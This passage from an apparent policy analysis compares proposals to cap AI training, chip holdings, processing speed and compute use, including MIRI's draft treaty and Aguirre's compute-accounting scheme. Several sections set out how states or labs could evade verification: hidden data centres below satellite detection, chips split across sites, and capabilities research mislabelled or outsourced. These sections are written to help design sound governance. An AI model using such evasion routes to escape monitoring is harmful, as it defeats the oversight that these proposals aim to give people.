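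A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to any run that further trains an existing model, though owners may keep using these models however much computing went into them. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the limit works out to about 450 billion tokens under the 6ND rule. That is 3% of the number it was first trained on, and enough for ordinary fine-tuning. The article doesn't specify whether two smaller runs on the same model would count as one.

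Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year as training methods improve. Their commentary extends the restrictions to better inference algorithms. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

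### What the chip articles restrict

Articles V, VI and VII deal with chips.

| Article | Main requirements | Limit on total chips | Limit on the amount of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, consolidation | Parties move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days, register the chips and get approval to move them | None | None |
| VI, production | Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility | None, but the Council may limit annual production | None |
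| VII, chip use | Inspectors continuously check that chips are not doing prohibited work | None | None |

Under the draft agreement, a state could own ten million chips and run permitted models on all of them, as long as it declared the chips and let inspectors in. Article VII requires inspectors to verify "total chip usage" at each site, but only to find prohibited work. If they can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. The technical body may also slow chips down or restrict the links between them to help inspectors tell inference from training, which would reduce inference as a side effect.

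The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each cluster outside monitored facilities, not to a country's total. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s can run 1,600 short-context copies of the example model, or 80 copies with long contexts. The draft forbids states to split a larger cluster to avoid the limit. But if a thousand universities each had 16 chips, they could run 1.6 million short-context copies without monitoring. Training a banned model would be much harder for them, since 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

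### Why the draft leaves inference free

Scher and colleagues want the world to keep the benefits of existing AI. They also expect this to attract countries to the agreement, because only members could buy and run AI chips. An agreement could not recall open-weight models anyway, and many of the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 were open-weight.

Another reason is that inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence, than to check whether a data centre is equipped for a large training run. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would hamper a large training run but still let the data centre serve users.

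If somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, however, the authors think governments must control inference as well as training. They think the same applies to a model that can automate much of AI development, because its copies could find algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. They warn that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures". In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* likewise describes frontier models of the time as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", but mentions anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up AI development inside the companies.

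By December 2026 the condition's part about AI development probably holds. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. People still choose most of the goals, but the condition requires only substantial automation. Whether the part about catastrophic harm holds is less clear. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but far from a catastrophe, and the strongest models have completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network only when the network had no active defenders.

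If the condition holds, by the paper's reasoning an agreement signed now, which would permit the models of 2026, needs controls on inference that the draft lacks.

A ban on research covers part of this gap in principle. Article VIII requires each state to stop prohibited research by any entity in its territory, so a government that had copies of a model do the research would still be in violation. But Article IX's verification methods are designed for human researchers. Inspectors would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. With the example model, a state with 100,000 H100s could run 500,000 long-context agents, a hundred times the number of researchers at those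 companies, and none of the agents would appear in employment records.

The threshold for approving training runs wouldn't cover much of this work either. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, 1/250 of the level at which Article IV requires approval. Inspectors could find such experiments only by examining what the chips in monitored facilities were doing.

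### From a limit on production to a cap on holdings

An agreement could limit how many chips there are to run the copies, instead of checking what the copies do. The draft comes closest to this in Article VI, which lets the Council limit the annual production of AI chips. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". It is meant to prevent a state from building up a large stock, leaving the agreement and then racing to superintelligence. The draft gives no figure, and either the United States or China could block one.

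*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes production limits a more regular part of its plan for halting large training runs. Countries or blocs would agree on quotas and divide them among their chipmakers, which would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. Inspectors would compare a secure record of every batch of wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) with the factory's output and shipping data. The paper compares this system to the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and to OPEC's coordination of oil production. It also proposes limits on how many chips each buyer may purchase, but doesn't suggest a number for either limit.

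A production limit restricts the yearly flow of chips, whereas a holdings cap restricts the stock. If production stays constant for long enough:

stock = chips produced per year × average years in use

If each chip lasts five years, a worldwide quota of about 4 million new chips a year would keep the stock at Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. If owners kept their chips running for eight years, the same quota would let the stock grow to 32 million. The quota also doesn't determine who gets the chips, so one state could increase its share by outbidding the others. Ceilings on buyers would help only if they applied to everything a buyer owns, including chips from before the agreement, and to all of a state's companies and agencies together.

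A holdings cap also needs a unit of measurement. A cap on processing speed alone would allow a state to hold 670,000 H20s instead of 100,000 H100s and run eight times as many long-context copies. Counting memory as well would solve this. The November version of the MIRI draft added memory to its measure of a cluster, which had previously counted only speed, in order to stop illicit training across many small sites. A cluster must now go into a monitored facility if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s on either measure.

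If a cap of 100,000 H100s used the same rule, a state could hold at most 8 million gigabytes of chip memory. That is enough for about 83,000 H20s, which could run 500,000 long-context copies of the example model, the same number that 100,000 H100s could run.

### What a holdings cap would bound

The number of copies a state can run at once is:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

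The table applies this to a cap of 100,000 H100s, using figures from earlier sections.

| Model and use | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per copy | Copies under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, short contexts | 5,000 | 50 | 10 million |
| DeepSeek's models, measured on H800s in 2025 | 1,070 | 21 | 5 million |
| Example model, contexts of 100,000 tokens | 220 | 44 | 500,000 |

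The cap limits only the number of chips. The state chooses the model, the context length and the speed of each copy, so the same cap allows anywhere from half a million to ten million copies. An agreement that capped the number of copies instead would be easy to evade, because a state could run fewer copies that each reason for longer.

Under a holdings cap, however, a state that runs more copies has less computing power for other uses. A chip running one more hacking agent can't also be used to reason longer about a problem, train a model or test a new algorithm. A run cap doesn't force this choice, because the state can always buy more chips and do all of these at once.

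### The same chips run more copies every year

The cost of a given level of performance has been falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, measuring cost as the total spent to run the whole index. The median decline was 73-fold per year. Epoch AI, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, had found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold.

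If all of this came from better software, a holdings cap would soon limit very little. At 73 times a year, an H100 that now runs five long-context agents would run nearly two million agents of the same ability after three years. That is hard to believe, and Ruiloba Portilla stresses that the figures are unstable. An average weighted toward the better-measured trends is 32,000 times a year, but it falls to 27 if one score threshold is left out. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model and a very expensive one, distorts the trend at that threshold.

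In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found much lower figures using a larger set of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They also measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for newer models often using more tokens. Among models that were the cheapest for their performance when released, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

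They then separated the causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight figure by the fall in hardware costs leaves the contribution of better algorithms, which here includes better training data and model designs. For the two benchmarks with enough data, the yearly factors are:

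| Benchmark | Total fall in cost | From competition | From cheaper hardware | From better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

A cap on chip holdings stops the hardware part, because a state at its limit has to retire chips with the same total speed and memory before it can install new ones, even if the new ones are cheaper or faster. Lower profit margins don't make a chip produce more tokens. Only the algorithmic part, about 3.2-fold a year, lets a fixed stock of chips run more copies of a model.

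That figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA, and it depends on the estimate for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that computing per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the algorithmic part to 3.5.

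| Yearly improvement | Copies on the same chips after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 73× (Ruiloba Portilla's median, if it were all software) | 73× | 389,000× |
| 50× (Epoch AI's median, if it were all software) | 50× | 125,000× |
| 3.2× (algorithms only) | 3.2× | 33× |

Even on the lowest row's figure, the parties would have to cut the cap by 69% every year to keep the number of copies at a given ability constant. A limit of 100,000 H100s would fall to 3,000 after three years, which any government would find hard to accept.

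The research restrictions could slow this down, since Article VIII covers algorithms for both training and inference. The cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would also help a little, by limiting how much more developers could spend on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes some of the fall in prices to this practice, which may involve training a small model for longer than usual or training it on the answers of a larger one.

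The improvement also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A cap would therefore lose its effect fastest on abilities that models have only just reached, the ones drafters worry about most. But a state that always wanted the best available performance might run fewer copies each year, because the cost of running the top-scoring models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

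### Finding hidden chips

A cap applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different methods detect smaller and smaller data centres. They concluded that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s draw. A site that size could run a million short-context copies of the example model, or 50,000 with long contexts.

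Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

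The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which software that classified satellite images found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. But they can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state tries to hide them. Electricity records would help only partly, because aluminium smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also draw a lot of power around the clock.

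Investigators can also use sales records to look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips would remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many as they could. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A million H100s could run 100 million short-context copies or 5 million long-context ones, although nobody suggests that a single government controls all the missing chips.

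Hidden chips do different damage to the two kinds of cap. At the speed the draft assumes for each chip, a secret site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so one such site is enough to break the ban on large training runs completely. Under a cap of 100,000 H100s, it would raise the state's holdings by only 10%. But a state that wants to run copies doesn't need everything in one place. It could put 1,000 chips in each of ten ordinary-looking buildings and run as many copies as on one large site, while a training run split across ten buildings needs special methods to cope with the slower links between them. (Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by DeepMind that reduced the bandwidth this takes by a factor of about 100.)

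Better algorithms also make hidden sites more useful. If the number of copies each chip can run grows 3.2-fold every year, the number of H100s needed for a million short-context copies falls from 10,000 to about 3,100 after one year and fewer than 1,000 after two. Running that many copies today takes a site large enough for satellites to find reliably, but by then it would fit in a site they probably couldn't find reliably.

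Secret stocks would at least be hard to replenish. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, the machines that print them and the memory they use, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Under Article V, even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, which makes it harder to report chips as scrap and keep using them. If production monitoring works, the hidden stock will shrink as the chips wear out over the next several years, though it could still run a lot of computation in the meantime.

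### What a cap would cost

A holdings cap, unlike a ban on particular uses, reduces the computing available to everyone. Hospitals, software companies and cyber attack investigators would compete with military planners and AI researchers for the same limited stock. Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips if monitoring production proved infeasible, and gave the lost value of peaceful applications as the main drawback. For the same reason, they did not propose switching off existing chips, although this would lengthen the time a state needs to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement.

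A cap that halved the world's stock of 20.2 million chips would remove about 10 million of them. At the 2025 price that the draft gives for H100s, roughly $31,000 each, those chips would have cost more than $300 billion. The value of their output is harder to estimate and could be much larger. A cap at today's level would cost less at first, but every new use of AI would have to replace an existing one or wait for better software.

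Dangerous uses might continue even if a cap made chips scarce. By the earlier estimates, the attack on Hugging Face needed at most about 5,600 chips and the search for a new enzyme system perhaps 56. A government with 100,000 H100s could reserve enough for several operations of that size and leave its companies with fewer. A cap would do more to restrain activities that need millions of copies of a model, such as replacing a large part of the workforce or automating research on a national scale.

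The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that counting chips is easier than judging how they are used. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep them from people who should not have them, and their performance is easy to measure. An inspector can count serial numbers without reading a ministry's files or deciding whether code will be used for defence or attack.

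This argument is convincing for declared chips and much weaker for hidden ones. Inspectors would also still have to check how chips are used, to make sure that nobody is training a banned model. But an agreement like MIRI's would already provide most of what a holdings cap needs. Its members would have to update their chip registers every 90 days and get approval to move any registered chip, and the Council could order a state that broke the rules to give up hardware.

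To turn this into a holdings cap, the parties would need to add a numerical limit for each state. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States could block any limit that would greatly reduce its lead in chips, and China could block any that would make that lead permanent.

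## Limits on how fast an AI system may run: the Aguirre and Miotti proposals

MIRI's draft agreement places almost no limits on inference. Two other plans would restrict it by capping processing speed, and would also cap the total FLOP used in training.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard caps on both the training and the operation of AI. Under the limits in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, governments would ban any AI whose outputs took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, or that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Closer control would begin at 10^18 FLOP/s.

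Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path* with several colleagues in 2024 as a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten record that it would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require licensing above 10^17, but they list these limits only as processing speeds. A ControlAI policy brief applies the lower limit to cloud providers and data centres. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti describes a limit on the total computing power of each data centre. The 10^19 limit therefore probably applies to one site, whereas Aguirre's 10^20 limit applies to one AI system, wherever its chips are.

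| Speed (FLOP/s) | Plan | What applies above it | H100s at full speed | Short-context copies of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | Aguirre | Ban | 101,000 | 10 million |
| 10^19 | Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10,100 | 1 million |
| 10^18 | Aguirre | Reports to a regulator; remote permission for fast-linked clusters | 1,010 | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | Miotti and colleagues | Licence for the data centre | 101 | 10,000 |

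The conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, and the figure of 100 is right only if the B200s use 4-bit numbers. A speed cap therefore needs a rule about precision, as the export-control measure TPP has. Otherwise, the same chips will count as fast or slow depending on the precision their software uses.

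### Why limit speed at all

Miotti wants to lengthen what arms-control experts call breakout time, the time a state would need to build something forbidden after it stops obeying an agreement. A state with a small data centre would have to smuggle in more chips or wait years for a banned training run to finish. The wait is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (speed × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, a data centre at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the most that *A Narrow Path* would allow. The delay would be shorter if a dangerous model needed less training. The same data centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in three days. Better training methods also shorten the time needed to train a model of a given ability.

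A state could also link several data centres for one run. Miotti said in the interview that the slower connections between them would make such a run inefficient, and that an international body would have to watch for it and punish it.

Aguirre is more concerned with how a system behaves once it is running, and his speed cap does not apply to training. He expects superintelligent systems to operate hundreds of times faster than people and to form groups more effective than any human organisation, so nobody could keep control of them. The speed cap is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly, and the cap on total computing is meant to stop it from becoming too powerful.

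A limit in FLOP/s is poorly suited to the second job. If one copy of the example model produced 10,000 tokens a second, 200 times the speed assumed so far, it would use 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or two millionths of Aguirre's cap. A model a hundred times larger running at that speed would use only 0.02% of the cap. Because the cap limits a system's total computation per second, it mostly restricts how many copies can run together and hardly affects how quickly one copy thinks.

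### Counting the computing behind an output

To apply a speed cap, a regulator has to decide where one AI system ends and another begins. Aguirre draws this boundary in the appendix *Compute accounting technical details* by starting from an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and working backwards.

The compute causal graph of an output is the set of all computations whose results, if changed, could have changed that output. It includes the model's inference, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI wrote some of the training data, the graph also includes the computations behind that AI, and so on. Computations are not traced back past a point where a person made a significant change to the input. When it is unclear whether one computation affected another, the regulator assumes that it did.

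Output Compute is the total FLOP in this graph. The Inference Compute Rate is how fast that total grows from one output to the next:

rate = (Output Compute of the next output − Output Compute of the last) ÷ time between them

For a single copy of the example model, the first token has an Output Compute of 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from training. Each further token adds 2 × 10^10 FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, the rate is 10^12 FLOP/s.

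This accounting includes some computing that an ordinary run cap misses. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. But if a developer trains several models and keeps only one, the training of the others does not count, so the developer could use a great deal of computing on trial runs and report only the run that produced the chosen model.

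### A million copies in three arrangements

A million short-context copies of the example model need about 10,000 H100s and together perform 10^18 useful FLOP/s. How many systems they form depends on how they communicate.

If each copy serves a different customer and never sees the others' work, no copy's result can affect another's. Their graphs overlap only in the training run, so each copy is a separate system running at 10^12 FLOP/s. The speed cap then doesn't limit how many copies can run.

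This separation would be hard to maintain on the open internet. A copy that searches the web may read a page written by another copy, and under Aguirre's cautious rule the computing done by the copy that wrote the page then counts as part of the reader's graph. If such links connected all the world's 20.2 million chips, each supplying 10^14 useful FLOP/s, the chips would count as one system running at 20 times the cap, even though nobody had designed them as one. Regulators would need to specify how much one copy must influence another before their computing is counted together.

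Copies that continually post their findings to a shared board count as one system under the definition, since any post could change any copy's next token. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked this way. A million such copies together run at 10^18 FLOP/s, 1% of the cap. Aguirre also offers the shortcut of using the full speed of the cluster doing the inference. By that measure, the same group runs at almost 10^19 FLOP/s, or almost 10% of the cap.

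When copies share their findings less often, the formula's result depends heavily on the period over which the rate is averaged. Suppose a copy reads an hour of work by all the copies just before it writes its next token. Its Output Compute rises by 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a fiftieth of a second, a rate of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 1,800 times the cap. If the output is instead a report that takes an hour to write, the rate is about 10^18 FLOP/s again. A workable law would have to specify the averaging period for inspectors to use.

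In the third arrangement, human editors read the copies' reports, rewrite the useful parts and send a digest to every copy. If the rewriting counts as a significant change, tracing stops at the editors, and the group is again a million separate systems. If the editors merely approve the reports and pass them on, the group is a single system.

A state could easily hire enough editors. The 949 sessions in Anthropic's enzyme search produced 19 reports in 21.5 hours. At that rate, a million copies would produce about 20,000 reports, which a thousand editors could handle at 20 each. Aguirre's purpose could still be met, because copies that wait a day for a digest cannot build on each other's work faster than people can read it. But the definition does not require the editors to understand the work or reject any of it.

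| Arrangement | Systems under the definition | Speed of each (FLOP/s) | Share of the 10^20 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 million | 10^12 | 0.000001% |
| Sharing continually | 1 | 10^18 | 1% |
| Sharing through editors who rewrite | 1 million | 10^12 | 0.000001% |
| Sharing through editors who only approve | 1 | 10^18 | 1% |

### Ten million linked copies are within the limit

The choice of arrangement matters little at Aguirre's level. Even if a regulator treated all linked copies as one system and counted every chip at full speed, the system could have 101,000 H100s, enough to run ten million short-context copies or about 500,000 copies that each hold 100,000 tokens. If the regulator counted only the operations the chips actually perform, the system could run up to 100 million short-context copies on about a million H100s.

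Aguirre writes elsewhere in the essay that people don't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". His speed cap would permit a server farm running ten million copies of the example model, which would be ten million digital geniuses if a model that small were capable enough. For a model with 10^12 active parameters, the same calculation gives about 100,000 copies.

His other cap, of 10^27 FLOP, would eventually affect such a group. In the main text, it applies to all the computation behind an output, including training and earlier inference. Ten million copies that constantly read each other's work add 10^19 useful FLOP every second, so they would reach the cap in a little over three years. After that, the group could produce nothing more until people had significantly changed what it reads. The appendix is less strict, because its table of risk levels applies the cap only to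 training.

Under Aguirre's plan, developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also need advance government approval of their safety plans, and would have to pay for any harm their systems did, even without negligence. Systems would be exempt from this strict liability if they stayed below a threshold set no higher than a tenth of the caps. A million linked copies on 10,000 H100s would be just under the highest threshold this allows. Even if strict liability applied, it would do little to deter a ministry that runs its own models in secret, since a victim would have to find out about the ministry's work and sue the state.

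Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is crude. He thinks it probably won't prevent general AI capable of serious disruption unless it is quite low, and that governments may have to lower it as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the chips that run the ten million copies could run about 330 million after three years.

### How chips might enforce a limit

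Enforcement could rely partly on the chips. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key that its owner could not extract, and would accept only instructions signed by an approved authority, which Aguirre calls the governor. Many data-centre chips already have some of the necessary security features. Manufacturers have also locked hardware remotely before. For example, Apple disables stolen phones, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

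Under a metered licence, the governor permits a chip to perform a certain amount of computation, and the chip then stops until it receives another permit. This limits speed only if the governor also limits how much computation it permits in a given period. To hold a system to 10^20 FLOP/s, for example, the governor would permit the system's chips a combined total of at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If each permit covers only a small amount of computation, the governor can shut the system down quickly by withholding the next one.

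Designs for this exist. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include licences that a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would check offline. Aguirre thinks that updates to existing chips could support a first version, but that a robust one needs new generations of hardware. Older chips without built-in security would need another kind of meter, and it is still unclear whether one can cover every case.

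A simpler method is to restrict connections by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. A list of 1,000 H100s limits the cluster to about 10^18 FLOP/s. Inspectors could impose a crude version today by controlling the cables, but a list that the chip itself enforces is still a proposal. Such lists would hamper a large training run, but copies of a model could still share their findings as text. At about four bytes a token, a million copies each writing 50 tokens a second produce 200 megabytes a second, which one ordinary data-centre cable can carry. The computers that host the chips could pass this text along without any direct connection between chips on different lists.

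Aguirre would require remote permission to run any cluster that has fast links between its chips and is capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The cluster would send usage data to the governor and request permission to continue. A state could avoid this by dividing its chips into groups of 1,000 H100s with slow links between the groups. It could still run the example model, which needs only one chip.

A state would also have to accept that a foreign party could switch off its data centres. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, usually Nvidia, and Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to that. Aguirre suggests that several governors could share this power, with each permit requiring a minimum number of signatures. But if both Washington and Beijing had to sign, either could shut down the other's AI by refusing.

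None of these methods is ready to support a treaty. In the 2024 interview, Miotti said that on-chip monitoring was at the prototype stage. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that solutions for controlling chips in monitored facilities were "not yet finalized", with cost and implementation still to work out. They would begin with on-site inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and would cut the power if these left doubts. Those methods can establish how fast a cluster runs. To apply Aguirre's definition, inspectors would also need records of what the models are doing, to determine which copies had read which results.

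### What the caps leave to a state

A speed cap restrains the largest single systems. Executive Order 14110 only required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, while Aguirre's plan would forbid them to run any single linked group of agents faster than that.

Under either limit, the United States and China could both keep adding chips. If American companies held all 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to named owners, and each matched an H100, the United States could run 155 separate systems at Aguirre's limit. China's 1.12 million chips would be enough for 11. At Miotti's lower limit, the American chips would fill about 1,550 data centres and the Chinese chips about 110. The United States would keep its fourteenfold lead in both cases.

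ControlAI does not appear to want a limit on the total. Writing for the group in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because it would not address the risks directly and dangerous AI could still be built.

Metered licences could nevertheless limit national totals. The authority that signs the permits could stop signing them once a state's chips had been licensed for a set number of FLOP that day, however many systems or sites they were divided among. Buying more chips would then give the state no extra computation, although it would have a larger stock ready if it ever broke the locks. Neither Aguirre's essay nor Miotti's account of his plan proposes such a limit.

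## Limits on what chips are used for: the Dean and Larsen plan

An authority that issued metered licences would know how much each state was computing, but not for what purpose. A use cap limits what chips are used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for one, though it covers companies, not states. In it, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, explain how a company could move most of its chips from developing better models to serving customers, and how outsiders could check that it had.

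### Logging, sorting, publishing and auditing

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets. Entries for inference include the model, the number of tokens, and the input and output text, unless a customer's zero-data-retention agreement prevents the company from storing that text. When an agent inside the company starts a research job, the log links the agent's inference entry to the job's entry. An auditor could then follow research done by copies of a model, which the interviews and employment records in MIRI's draft would miss.

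Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. That includes experiments on algorithms, generating training data, training stronger models, and all the inference that supports this work. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.

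Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will match exactly what speeds up AI. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that does speed up AI, but they mostly ignore activities that take very little computing. Barnett's list of past innovations is a reason to worry about ignoring them, since the experiments behind several of those innovations used hardly any computing.

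The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its own error. It also describes about 30 projects that it does not count as capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of that computing went to disguised capabilities projects, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. At 2% the chance is 45%, but a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognise the disguised project from the company's own description.

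Dean and Larsen want companies to be penalized for false reports. They would have companies first report the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real liability.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A published share would mean little unless readers knew which level the audit had provided.

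### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with an imaginary company.

| Use of the company's computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' inference that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other inference for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

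The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%, which would leave capabilities research with 30% of its former computing, both for experiments and for the AI copies that design them. At λ = 0.5, having 30% as many copies would reduce effective effort to 55% of its former level. With equal weights, the earlier formula for research progress then gives 39% of the old pace at ρ = −1 and 41% at ρ = 0, so the dispute over how far experiments are a bottleneck makes almost no difference here. If people did all the thinking and only the experiments shrank, the pace would fall to between 47% and 55% of its old level.

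That calculation assumes a fixed number of chips, but the cap is a share, so a company can restore its research computing by buying more. If its stock doubled every year, 20% of the larger stock would equal 66% of the original stock after about 21 months. A cap on the total chip-hours spent on capabilities research would not rise as the company bought chips, though better algorithms would still make each hour more productive.

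The plan is meant to delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay it by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's.

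A cap on training runs would not limit research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that if companies delay only their training runs, better methods will pile up unused. Capability could then jump when somebody approves a run, and China could steal the methods in the meantime.

Another option is a deployment lag, which lets a company use models for AI research only once they reach a certain age, say six months. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better, because it slows research immediately. Ideally, they would combine the two.

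In the example, customers receive 32 of the 46 percentage points taken from capabilities work, while safety and other research receive only 7. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take chips for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. In one scenario, taking them from customers, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also took chips from capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. The starting probability is an assumption, and the reduction depends on how quickly safety research produces results. Still, the finding is an argument for giving customers a smaller share of the chips taken from capabilities research.

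### How a company could cheat

Lifland divides cheating into misleading auditors about the computing they see and doing the forbidden work on computing they don't see. Dean and Larsen's diagram marks seven attacks, five on the logs and two on the later steps. The two worry most about work that moves to computing outside the company and about capabilities research labeled as something else, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. A research team under pressure to stay below 20% might sincerely describe a borderline project as safety work.

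Because the plan favours customers, it is hard to police computing that a company buys from outside. A company could pay a contractor to do AI research with the company's own public model, and the log would record this as ordinary customer inference. It could also buy inference from a rival. Auditors would have to find out what some customers did and whether the results went back to the company.

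Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan could withstand this pressure. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company reporting 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%. By the same formula as before, research would run at about half its original pace instead of 40%, so the cap would still produce most of the intended slowdown. Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, and nobody has yet tested the 6% figure against a company trying to deceive its auditors.

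### Hacking and ordinary work remain free

The plan addresses automated AI research more directly than any of the other caps. It covers the AI copies that propose experiments as well as the chips that run them, including experiments far too small for a cap on training runs to restrict. It also covers the research that makes each year's permitted models more capable for the same training FLOP.

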